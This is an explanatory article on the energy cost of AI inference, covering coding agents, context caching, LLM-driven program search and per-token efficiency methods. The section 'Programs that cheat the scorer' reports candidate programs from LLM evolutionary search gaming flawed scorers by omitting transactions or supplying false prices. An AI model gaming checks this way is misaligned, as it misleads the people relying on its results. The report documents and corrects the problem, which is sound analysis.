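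Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison in dollars, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger model. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 in one attempt. When it judged three of its own answers, it solved 52, at $0.176 per problem. Opus solved 57 in one attempt, at $0.103 per problem. On programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems in one attempt for less than half of Opus's cost, and extra computation could have solved at most one more.

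Prices are only a rough guide to energy use. DeepSeek charges about half as much for the same computation at off-peak times, which would make the three judged answers cheaper than one from Opus.

These comparisons also leave out the energy used to train a model to reason. Morrison and colleagues measured roughly 93,000 extra kilowatt-hours for the largest Olmo 3 model, enough to power about 24 million long queries at 3.91 watt-hours each. A popular service would soon answer that many, but a model with few users might never save enough energy to justify the training.

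## Agents that reread their own context

Like models that reason at length, agents write many tokens, but they have already processed most of the tokens they process. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a file search or a command line. The program sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model replies without requesting a tool.

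The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the instructions, the tool descriptions, the model's earlier replies and all the tool results. Engineers call this text the context. Couch (2026) reports in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that the instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took up almost 20,000 tokens before he typed anything. When he asked the agent to familiarise itself with a project, it had to list and search the files, so one short message set off five to ten large calls.

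### Tokens read over many steps

Suppose a task starts with a context of c tokens and each step adds g tokens. The first call reads c tokens, the second c + g, the third c + 2g, and so on. Over s steps, the total is:

> tokens read = s·c + g·s(s − 1)/2

The table uses a starting context of 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step.

| Steps | Context at the last step | Tokens read in total |
|---|---|---|
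| 50 | 108,000 | 2.95 million |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10.9 million |

Doubling the steps multiplies the tokens read by 3.7, because the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Two separate 50-step tasks would read only 5.9 million tokens in total.

Contexts in real use are often longer. *TokTier* (2026) reanalyses data on 43 developers from *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions. In these data, the median Claude Code step reread 126,180 tokens and added only 857.

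*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Over a session, the average number of tokens reread per call grew 5.3-fold, from 70,000 to 372,000. Within a single task, it grew only 1.4-fold. At the start of a task, 83% of the context was material from earlier tasks.

### What caching removes

Providers store, or cache, the results for text the model has already processed, so it doesn't have to repeat prefill for the entire context at every step. With caching, only 108,000 of the 2.95 million tokens in the 50-step example need prefill, and the other 96% are cache reads. The share is similar in real use, at 95.7% in the TraceLab data and 94.8% for the engineer. At the company in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code requests averaged about 480,000 input tokens, of which 99.3% were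 cache reads.

Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, measured what prefill costs when nothing is cached. They sent prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens to a Mistral model that uses 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token. Each prompt began with random text, so the server couldn't reuse earlier results. For one request at a time on two H200 GPUs, this formula fitted the GPU energy of prefill, where I is the number of input tokens:

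> prefill energy (Wh) = 3.47 × 10⁻⁶ × I + 9.97 × 10⁻¹¹ × I²

The first term covers passing each token through the model, and the second covers comparing each token with the others. The second term exceeds the first above about 35,000 tokens. The formula puts the energy for prefill at 1.3 watt-hours for 100,000 tokens and 4.7 watt-hours for 200,000.

When an agent's cache expires, the model has to process the cached context again. *TokTier* reports that 96% of the next step's input came from the cache after a pause of less than a minute, but only 70% after 5 to 15 minutes and 17% after more than an hour. Most of the prefill for a long session therefore runs again when a developer returns to it after lunch.

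Energy doesn't always grow as fast as the number of tokens read. *Where Should Agents Live?* (Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues, 2026) also derives that the number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of steps, but shows that energy does so only when prefill dominates. In its tests on an A100 GPU, carrying the full history through six rounds increased energy use by 33% for one small model and 22% for another. According to the paper, caching makes prefill grow only in proportion to the number of steps, but an agent whose steps run on different servers may lose this benefit.

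### What caching leaves

Even with caching, the chips must read the stored context again for every new token. If each step in the example writes 400 tokens, the chips read about 1.2 billion stored tokens over 50 steps and 4.4 billion over 100. This work grows with the square of the number of steps, even if the cache never expires.

Vartziotis and colleagues measured how much of their decoding time open models spend rereading context. With a context of about 93,000 tokens, reading it took 68% of each decoding step for Llama 3.3 70B and 45% for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 1–3% at 1,000 tokens. The Llama result is less certain because the shared server kept reloading the model. For gpt-oss-20b and a smaller Qwen model, caching cut prefill time by at least 91% but left the median time per output token almost unchanged.

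These are shares of time, not energy, when a server handles one request at a time. They would probably be higher on a busy server, because it reads the model's parameters once for a whole batch of requests but reads each request's context separately.

In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) estimated inference energy with a formula fitted to 13 models on H100 GPUs. They applied it to the median request to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which had 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them cached, and 247 tokens of output. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in joules (3,600 joules make a watt-hour), along with the figure for a request that contains only the 5,000 new tokens.

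| | 5,000 tokens, no history | 68,000 tokens, no caching | 68,000 tokens, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 89 J | 1,208 J | 89 J |
| Reading the stored context | 43 J | 574 J | 574 J |
| Other work on output tokens | 6 J | 6 J | 6 J |
| Total | 138 J | 1,788 J | 669 J |

Caching cuts the energy by 63%, but the cached request still uses 4.8 times as much as the short one. An additional output token takes 2.35 joules instead of 0.20.

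These figures are extrapolations, since the researchers fitted the formula to inputs of at most 4,096 tokens. The formula also assumes that prefill energy rises in proportion to input length. Krupp and colleagues' measurements contradict this for long inputs, so the formula may understate how much caching saves.

Long contexts also reduce the number of users a server can handle at once, which is one reason Oviedo and colleagues estimate that agentic queries use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones.

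Users can avoid some of the rereading by starting a new session for each task. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that this would have cut the engineer's energy use by about 60%. The real saving would be smaller, because the agent would have to find some of the discarded information again.

### Hausfather's eight weeks with Claude Code

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, analysed his own use of agentic AI from 31 May to 25 July 2026 in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink). His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads, and 0.4% were output.

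His central estimate is 170 kWh of data-centre electricity, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 watt-hours per prompt, roughly 600 times the median Gemini prompt. Multiplying his 1,138 prompts by the published per-prompt figures for chatbots would have given 0.3 kWh.

His use averaged 3.0 kWh a day and peaked at about 11 kWh, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis. At the US average of 341 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, a year at his average rate would emit about 370 kg, slightly more than a year of running an electric clothes dryer. He puts this at about 2% of an average American's footprint. Anthropic doesn't disclose where its data centres are, so the carbon intensity is an assumption.

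### From tokens to kilowatt-hours

The token counts are reliable because Claude Code logs them for every call in four classes: new input, cache writes (new input that the provider processes and stores), cache reads and output. Hausfather converted them to energy by multiplying the count in each class by an estimate of energy per token. He used three sets of estimates, from Watershed (a carbon-accounting company), Couch, and claude-carbon (a tool that infers energy from prices).

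The weakest assumption is that reading a cached token takes 10% as much energy as processing a new input token. Hausfather took this ratio from Anthropic's prices and tested 1% and 25% as bounds. Raising the ratio from 1% to 25% increases his estimate from about 70 to 330 kWh, or nearly 11 kWh per percentage point. At 10%, cache reads therefore account for about 110 kWh of his 170 kWh estimate.

Research on energy suggests a higher ratio. For the Copilot request, Krupp and colleagues' formula implies that reading a stored token takes about 17% of the energy needed to process it afresh and then read it, while Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' formula implies about 32%. Vartziotis and colleagues' estimate for a typical Claude Code request implies 28%. The ratio varies between calls because the chips read the stored context again for each output token, so a call that writes 1,000 tokens requires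 about ten times as much of this reading as one that writes 100.

At a ratio of 30%, Hausfather's total would be about 390 kWh. This may be too high, because his figure for output tokens may already include some of the reading.

The estimate for new input is also uncertain and may be too high. Couch's version comes from an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would use 40 watt-hours on a request with 100,000 input tokens. Krupp and colleagues' formula gives about 2 watt-hours of GPU energy for a request of the same size. Their model is probably much smaller than those Hausfather used, which could explain much of the difference, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

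Two of Hausfather's three methods estimate energy from prices, and his 10% figure for cache reads also comes from prices, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears. Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, starts instead with a server that could run Kimi K3, an open model, and would draw about 12.7 kilowatts before cooling. But for the rest of his AI use, he also relies on prices, assuming that impact scales with cost.

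### Couch's lower estimate

Couch estimated that his median Claude Code session used 41 watt-hours, compared with about 600 for Hausfather's. The difference comes from session size. Couch's had 24 calls and 592,439 tokens, while Hausfather's had more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens, including those used by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Hausfather's session therefore had over four times as many calls and averaged up to four times as many tokens per call.

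Per token, Couch's estimate is the higher of the two. The table compares it with Hausfather's and with two estimates that Vartziotis and colleagues made for their engineer. One uses EcoLogits, a tool that estimates GPU energy from output tokens alone, and the other uses their own method, which also counts the energy used to read the stored context.

| Estimate | Tokens | Energy | Per million tokens |
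|---|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues, with EcoLogits | 1.0 billion | 10 kWh | 10 Wh |
| The Climate Brink, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 Wh |
| Couch, median session | 0.6 million | 0.041 kWh | 69 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, own method | 1.0 billion | 248 kWh | 248 Wh |

The first figure is almost certainly too low for agents, because EcoLogits estimates the same GPU energy for a context of 1,000 tokens as for one of 300,000. The last figure, which has a range of 105 to 585 kWh, is probably too high. Vartziotis and colleagues place it towards the high end of what is plausible. The true figure is probably between the two, but nobody has published metered energy for a commercial coding agent, and Hausfather's range of 70 to 330 kWh looks too narrow.

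Couch calls his use of prices "pretty silly", but he checked the result against an estimate of Anthropic's total power use for inference. He divided his daily energy use by his daily spending and multiplied by the company's revenue of about $10 billion a year, which gave 85 megawatts. A researcher at Epoch AI had estimated at least 80. This suggests that Couch's figure isn't far too high, though it could be too low, because 80 megawatts is a minimum.

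Their daily totals differ much less than their figures per session. Couch's median day used 1.3 kWh, as much as 32 of his median sessions. He typically ran two or three sessions at a time for a few hours, so a few long sessions probably used most of the electricity. As with Gemini, the median is a poor guide to the total.

### Why the prompt is a poor unit

A prompt to an agent may lead to one model call or a hundred, and even a single call can be large. In a study by Vartziotis and colleagues, an engineer's requests for explanations from Claude Code usually needed no tools, but the median request still processed 182,000 tokens because the model reread the session so far. The number of calls, the position in the session and the choice of model explained 89% of the variation in tokens per task. The type of task alone explained 6%, so it is a poor predictor of how much energy a response uses.

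Total tokens are a better measure, but they still count cache reads the same as output, which takes much more energy per token. The energy for an output token also depends on how much context comes before it. For carbon accounting, the most useful record is the model and the four token counts for each call.

Even these logs can give wrong totals. Claude Code repeats the same counts on several lines, so adding up every line more than doubles the total. Vartziotis and colleagues also found that the main session's log included only each subagent's last call, which left out nine-tenths of the subagents' tokens.

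Comparing agents requires a unit based on the work they do. Sustainable AI Group now publishes estimates for light, typical and heavy agentic sessions, which are more informative than a figure per prompt. But it assigns every model the same number of tokens, so its estimates don't reflect the energy saved when a model finishes the work in half as many steps. Energy per completed task, the measure Mytton prefers, would reflect that difference, as long as it included the energy used in failed attempts.

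## Language models searching for better programs

An agent usually stops when it has finished its task, whereas a program search keeps calling a language model, thousands or even millions of times, to improve one piece of code. This takes a lot of energy, but a better program can save energy every time it runs, so the search might eventually save as much energy as it used.

### Propose, score, keep, edit

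Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, described Google DeepMind's FunSearch, an early system of this kind. The user supplies a starting program, which can be trivial, and a scoring program that measures how well any candidate does. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two programs from its archive, favouring high scorers, and puts them in a prompt.
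2. A language model writes a new program based on them.
3. The scoring program runs the new program and gives it a score.
4. The new program joins the archive, unless it failed to run or gave invalid output.

Researchers call this evolutionary search, because programs with high scores appear in more prompts and so leave more descendants.

One of FunSearch's tasks was to pack items of different sizes, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch started from this rule and found a better one, which uses that bin only when the item would nearly fill it. On a test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more.

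AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's later system, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch edited single functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from larger models, while FunSearch used millions from small ones, according to Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

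The width of a search is the number of independent runs, from which the user keeps the best result. Its depth is the number of successive improvement steps in each run. Forty runs of 200 steps produce 8,000 candidate programs, which researchers call proposals. A search with no depth is the repeated sampling described earlier.

### Where the energy goes

The model uses energy both to write each proposal and to read a prompt that grows as the search proceeds. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this growth using the logs of 600 searches. They ran three methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each pair of method and task, all using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini.

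A proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the method and the task. An independent sample used only 4,000 to 6,000, because its prompt contains just the task description. An evolutionary prompt also contains the program to be edited and part of the archive.

Each proposal took 1.3 to 1.8 model calls on average, because of retries and the extra calls that some methods make to steer the search. A full run of 8,000 proposals, using one method on one task, took 108 million to 309 million tokens.

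Testing the candidate programs takes energy too. FunSearch typically used 15 processes to generate programs and 150 to evaluate them on ordinary processors. AlphaEvolve's evaluations can run for hours on accelerators. Georgiev and colleagues gave every candidate a fixed running time, so the processor time for testing rose in proportion to the number of model calls. In most of their searches, each candidate was itself a search program that could examine millions of mathematical objects, which moved much of the work from the language model to programs running on cheaper hardware.

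Thorough tests take longer, but quick ones may lead the search to pick the wrong program. *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs* (2026), a case study of OpenEvolve, notes this trade-off and recommends counting the resources used for evaluation as well as those used by the model.

### Evolution against independent sampling

To show that evolution helps, researchers usually compare its proposals with the same number of independent samples. But a proposal takes about six times as many tokens as a sample, so this gives evolution about six times the token budget. Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens. In the table, a ratio above 1 means evolution found the better program, and each range covers the three methods.

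| Task | Tokens per proposal ÷ tokens per sample | Score ratio, equal proposals | Score ratio, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points out in a triangle) | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast (sending data cheaply between data centres) | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
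| PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the same number of tokens, evolution outperformed sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs of method and task, and by 23–28% in three others, all on the Heilbronn problem. In the remaining pair, OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, sampling did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of accounting, but their figures support a weaker claim. Once they had removed programs that cheated, evolution had little advantage on most of these tasks even when they compared equal numbers of proposals, with 11 of the 15 pairs within 5%. Switching to equal numbers of tokens reduced its average advantage only from 9% to 7%.

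The researchers point out that the comparison also favours sampling. They had enough samples for only 28 to 48 million tokens per task, so they judged evolution on about a fifth of its full runs. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, whereas doubling the number of samples had improved sampling's best score by at most 3.6%, and by less than 0.5% on three tasks. With a larger budget, evolution's lead would probably have been greater.

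Counting tokens may favour sampling in another way, because most of the extra tokens in an evolutionary proposal are input, which takes much less energy per token than output. Suppose a proposal and a sample each have 3,000 output tokens, but the proposal has 20,000 input tokens and the sample has 2,000. If an output token takes ten times as much energy as an input token, the proposal uses 4.6 times as many tokens as the sample but only about 1.6 times as much energy. Sampling would therefore get fewer attempts in a comparison at equal energy than in one at equal tokens.

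The results also depend on the model. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's advantage was 17–26% on the Heilbronn problem and 1–7% on circle packing, much as before. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, its advantage averaged 30% and exceeded 50% on Cloudcast, where it had shown almost no advantage with gpt-5-mini. Someone choosing a method to save energy would have to test it with their own model and task.

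Adding structure to the loop can make it worse. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict the result of a test, run the test and explain any difference from the prediction. On a task of finding patterns in DNA, the full system scored below independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. A bare loop, which showed the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt, did better than the full system and gave more improvement per token. This was a single task, but the result suggests that much of a long prompt may not be worth processing.

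### Programs that cheat the scorer

An evolutionary search favors programs that score well, even when they do so because of a mistake in the scoring program. In Oved and colleagues' logs, AdaEvolve's top-scoring transaction scheduler had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but it seemed five times as good as the best independent sample because the scoring program didn't check that every transaction was included. When the researchers removed such programs, the ratio between AdaEvolve's best result and the best independent sample fell from 5.06 to 1.02.

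In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick, and more than a third of all candidates got the same false score. Most of the tokens that produced them were wasted, as was the processor time for testing them.

On Cloudcast, some programs supplied their own false network prices, and the scorer used those to calculate the cost. Rerunning the programs gave the same false result, so the researchers had to compare the programs' prices with the real network's. The scorers for both mathematical tasks checked the output properly and accepted no false results.

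Checking for cheats doesn't have to take much energy. The researchers re-ran a candidate only if it would have become the best so far, which meant about six re-runs per search instead of 200. They also suggest having the search record how much of the task each program completes, which would have made the re-runs unnecessary.

### Wider or deeper

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined how to divide a budget between width (the number of runs) and depth (the number of steps in each run). The study came a month before their paper on tokens and used the same three methods and five tasks. They calculated the expected best score for every combination of up to 40 runs and 200 steps, whereas most papers report only one combination, usually a single long run.

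The best combination of number of runs and steps per run varied widely. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. The choice seems to matter little here, because neither method gained much from a larger search. Forty full runs used forty times as many proposals as one, but scored only 0.01% higher for EvoX and 0.06% higher for OpenEvolve.

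On the Heilbronn problem, the same increase in width, from one run to forty, raised EvoX's score by 19%. AdaEvolve led after one run, but EvoX led after forty. At EvoX's average of about 22,000 tokens per proposal, forty runs take roughly 178 million tokens, compared with 4.5 million for one run.

Oved and colleagues also found that extra depth often stopped helping well before 200 steps. One of their main examples is weak evidence for this. AdaEvolve's transaction schedulers peaked after 40 steps, but it got its top score by leaving out transactions, a trick it found early.

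The paper counts proposals rather than tokens, which understates the energy used by long runs. The prompts grow during a run, so 200 steps in one run take more tokens than 20 steps in each of ten runs. The best split by energy would probably use somewhat more runs, with fewer steps in each, than the split the paper reports.

Nobody can yet reliably predict the best split for a new task, although cost-aware controllers such as FrugalEvo try to adjust a search as it runs. Smith's main search used 98 million tokens but had found its best program after about 10 million. Stopping then would have saved about 90% of the tokens, but Smith couldn't have known at the time that no further improvement was coming.

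### Parallel threads and cheaper models

Researchers can speed up a search by running more of it in parallel. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with between 2 and 20 parallel threads on a mathematical inequality. With 20 threads, it beat the best published result much sooner but took more model calls in total. The threads shared their discoveries, but each kept generating programs without waiting for the others' results. Using fewer threads for longer cost less, so it probably used less energy too.

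They also compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls on the same inequality, so the whole search would have cost roughly 7–13% as much if the calls were of similar length. A price gap this large probably reflects a real difference in energy use.

The cheap model did less well on a harder problem, where it failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Mixing models may be a good compromise. Some searches that used only expensive models did worse than searches that occasionally used a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions added variety.

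### An estimate for one search

Studies of program search rarely report energy use, but some give enough information to estimate it roughly. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for an algorithm that could play many games well. Each of their five runs produced about 6,400 candidate programs and used about 300 million input tokens and 550 million output tokens, including the model's reasoning and its attempts to repair broken code.

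The researchers didn't estimate the energy, so we estimate it here from Oviedo and colleagues' median of 3.91 watt-hours for long queries. These queries have about 5,000 output tokens, which works out to about 0.78 watt-hours per thousand tokens.

> 550 million tokens × 0.78 Wh per thousand tokens ≈ 430 kWh
>
> Location-based: 430 kWh × 345 g/kWh ≈ 148 kg of CO2e
>
> Market-based: 430 kWh × 94 g/kWh ≈ 40 kg of CO2e

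This is about two and a half times The Climate Brink's estimate for eight weeks of heavy work with a coding agent. Several things are missing from it.

| Left out | Possible addition |
|---|---|
| Reading 300 million input tokens | 1–120 kWh |
| Testing 6,400 candidates | about 80 kWh |
| Idle machines and networking | about 130 kWh |
| The other four runs | about 1,700 kWh |
| Any search after the best program appeared | unknown |
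| Making the hardware | unknown |

The range for input tokens runs from Krupp and colleagues' measurements of a fairly small model to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues aimed to keep each round of test games to 25–30 minutes on four processor cores. If every candidate took 30 minutes and each core accounted for an assumed 6 watts, testing would use 77 kWh. The allowance for idle machines is the factor of 1.31 that Oviedo and colleagues use.

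The 430 kWh estimate may be much too high, because the search used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google designed to be fast and cheap. Flash is probably smaller than the large models that Oviedo and colleagues simulated, so the chips would have fewer parameters to read for each token. Their figure for a model with 70 billion parameters is less than a third of their figure for the large ones, and using it would lower the estimate to about 125 kWh. Google doesn't publish the size of its Flash models, so either estimate could be far off.

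### Whether a discovery repays its energy

The best-known case for using program search to save energy comes from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system announced in 2025. AlphaEvolve found a rule that helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to Google's machines. Google reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

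The time a discovery takes to repay its energy is:

> break-even time = energy per search × searches per success ÷ power saved

Suppose a company's servers draw 1,000 megawatts (an invented figure). If the rule saved 0.7% of that, or 7 megawatts, it would take less than four minutes to offset the energy used by a 430 kWh search. Google DeepMind hasn't published how much energy its search used, but the rule would offset even 430,000 kWh, a thousand times as much, in less than three days.

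However, recovering 0.7% of computing capacity is different from saving 0.7% of electricity. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the rule targets "stranded" resources, such as idle processors on a machine that has run out of memory. Using those processors makes the machine draw more power. Google DeepMind says the benefit is completing more tasks with the same computing resources, and doesn't claim that electricity use fell.

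If Google would otherwise have installed more machines, it still avoids the emissions from making them and the electricity they would have drawn while idle. An idle server draws about 45% of its peak power, so idle power makes up about 60% of what a half-busy server draws. On that basis, the invented company would save about 4 megawatts instead of 7, and a 430 kWh search would break even in about six minutes. If the company instead filled the recovered capacity with extra work, its electricity use would rise.

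A fair calculation must also include failed searches. On one of FunSearch's hardest problems, only 4 of 140 runs found the record result, or one in 35. Thirty-five runs of 430 kWh each would use about 15,000 kWh, and the hypothetical company would save that much in around four hours. Failed runs barely affect the result here because a small improvement applies to so many machines.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. A 1% saving on the 310 GWh that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4 would be 3.1 GWh, about 7,000 times the energy used by the game-playing search. The link to energy savings is more direct here, because shorter training uses less electricity unless the developer uses the time saved for more training. Google DeepMind's engineers might also have found the same improvement later, in which case only the savings from finding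 it sooner should be attributed to the search.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added more examples, including a 20% cut in the extra data that one of Google's databases writes to storage. The company gave no energy figures for these either.

The argument is much weaker for programs that run less often. Smith's DNA program takes 0.30 seconds per dataset, compared with 3.26 seconds for the standard tool. Developing it took 229 million tokens, or about 12 kWh at The Climate Brink's average for agentic work. If the program runs on one processor core that accounts for 6 watts, biologists would have to analyse about 2.5 million datasets before it saved as much energy as its development used. The program is also more accurate, which may be a better reason to have developed it.

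Some searches never save as much energy as they use. *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs* reports no significantly new algorithm. When Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, it improved on the best known solution in about 20% of them. Those results are valuable as mathematics whether or not they save any electricity.

Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a Google product manager. Few customers have as many machines as Google, so a 0.7% improvement would take far longer to save as much carbon as the same search emitted.

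## Making each token cheaper

Reducing the energy per token cuts the emissions of chats, agents and program searches, as long as they use the same number of tokens as before. Most methods target decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, because *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) and other studies find that decode usually takes most of the energy.

### What sets the energy of a token

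The chips read the model's parameters (weights) once for a whole batch of requests, but read each request's stored context separately. They draw power for as long as the work takes, even when many of their circuits are idle.

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, combine these costs in one equation:

> energy per token = c + a × (weights ÷ batch size) + b × stored context + P × time per token

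The weights and context are in gigabytes, and the time per token is the run's length divided by the number of tokens written for all users. The researchers fit the four constants separately for each model and chip. For Qwen2.5-7B on NVIDIA's GH200, c is 0.012 joules, a is 0.119 joules per gigabyte, b is 0.180 joules per gigabyte and P is 140 watts.

With 12 requests in the batch and about 6,100 tokens of context each, this model used 0.323 joules per token. It has about 14 gigabytes of weights, and each request's context takes up about 0.35 gigabytes, so the energy divides roughly like this:

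| Part of the equation | Energy per token |
|---|---|
| Weights, shared by 12 requests | 0.14 J |
| Stored context | 0.06 J |
| Time | 0.11 J |
| Constant | 0.01 J |

These shares come from a statistical fit, because nobody can meter them separately, but they show where savings are possible. Doubling the batch size halves the value in the first row and usually shortens the time per token, but leaves the context row unchanged.

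Niu and colleagues tested the equation on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two generations of chips. For workloads they hadn't used to fit it, its predictions were within 3.73% of the measured energy. However, these predictions used the measured time per token, and leaving it out raised the largest errors on the newer chip to 28–35%. Anyone planning a new service would therefore also need a good forecast of its speed. The equation covers only the GPUs' energy use, and only for models that have 16-bit parameters and use all of them for every token.

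### Larger batches

Serving more requests at once is the most effective way to save energy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that going from one request to 64 on a single H100 cut the energy per token 43- to 47-fold. *Where Do the Joules Go?* reports only a three- to fivefold saving, probably because its baseline batches were already partly full.

Larger batches slow each user's output, though the delay can be small. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, found that raising the batch size from 1 to 32 lengthened the wait between a user's tokens by 9–34% on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

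Memory often limits batch size before delay does, because every request needs space for its context. *Where Do the Joules Go?* gives an example in which adding a second GPU saved energy. One H100 running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B had room for only 64 requests at a time, but two had room for 2,048, and the lowest achievable energy per token fell by 68%.

### Lower precision

Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits. Quantization reduces this to 8 or 4 bits, so the chips have less data to move. On a consumer GPU handling eight requests at a time, a 4-bit format cut the energy per token of Qwen3-8B by 41%, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) lists savings of up to 79% from 3- or 4-bit formats.

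But lower precision sometimes uses more energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models. At batches of 8 to 16, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. At batches of 65 to 256, it used less in 11 of 12, by a median of 11%. Converting numbers to 8 bits takes extra steps, and a small batch involves too little arithmetic for the chip's faster 8-bit circuits to make up for them.

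Formats that store weights in fewer bits but still use 16-bit arithmetic work better in small batches. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights made models 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast with one request at a time but no faster with 256 at once, although the 256-request result comes from a single model.

In the same study, 8-bit versions lost no more than 0.77 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The 4-bit versions lost 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU and up to about 4 on school-level mathematics problems. Operators should test a 4-bit model on the work it will do, because an average score can hide a larger loss on one kind of task.

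### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen 3 30B A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. *Where Do the Joules Go?* found that this model took 28% as much energy per token as Qwen 3 32B, a dense model of similar total size.

Using a tenth of a model's parameters for each token doesn't cut its energy use to a tenth, partly because the tokens in a batch need different experts. Pina and De Silva (2026), in *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing*, counted the experts used by Qwen 3 30B A3B, which has 128 in each layer and sends each token to 8 of them. A batch of 64 tokens needed 77 experts on average, so the chips had to read 60% of them at every step. Each of those experts processed only about seven tokens, whereas in a dense model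 all 64 would have shared the same weights.

Larger batches also slow these models more. In Ma and colleagues' tests, raising the batch size from 1 request to 32 made the wait between tokens 2.5 to 4.0 times as long. *The qs Inequality* (2026) points out that the whole model also has to stay in memory, which leaves less room for stored context.

Pina and De Silva reduced the energy per token by 12% at a batch size of 16 and 18% at a batch size of 64 by routing tokens to experts that the rest of the batch already needed. Scores on two tests hardly changed, but each test had only 500 questions, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed.

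The number of active parameters, those a model uses for each token, does not reliably predict energy use. On a Jetson, a small computer for robots and other devices, a mixture-of-experts model used 2.1 times as much energy per token as a dense model with nearly as many active parameters, according to *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026).

### Distillation into smaller models

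In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model has fewer weights to read and leaves more memory free for larger batches. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a model with 32 billion parameters used 2.7 to 3.0 times as much energy per token as one with 8 billion.

Oviedo and colleagues credit distillation with cutting energy use by a factor of 5 to 10. They cite Google's study of Gemini, which lists distillation among its methods but gives no separate figure for it. The saving depends on how small the model can be while still doing the job, and small models tend to lose the most accuracy on questions that test knowledge. Training the small model also takes energy, which matters if few people use it.

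### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding lets a model write several tokens each time it reads its weights. A small drafting program guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. The main model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. These checks mean the method need not reduce quality, and it usually produces answers faster.

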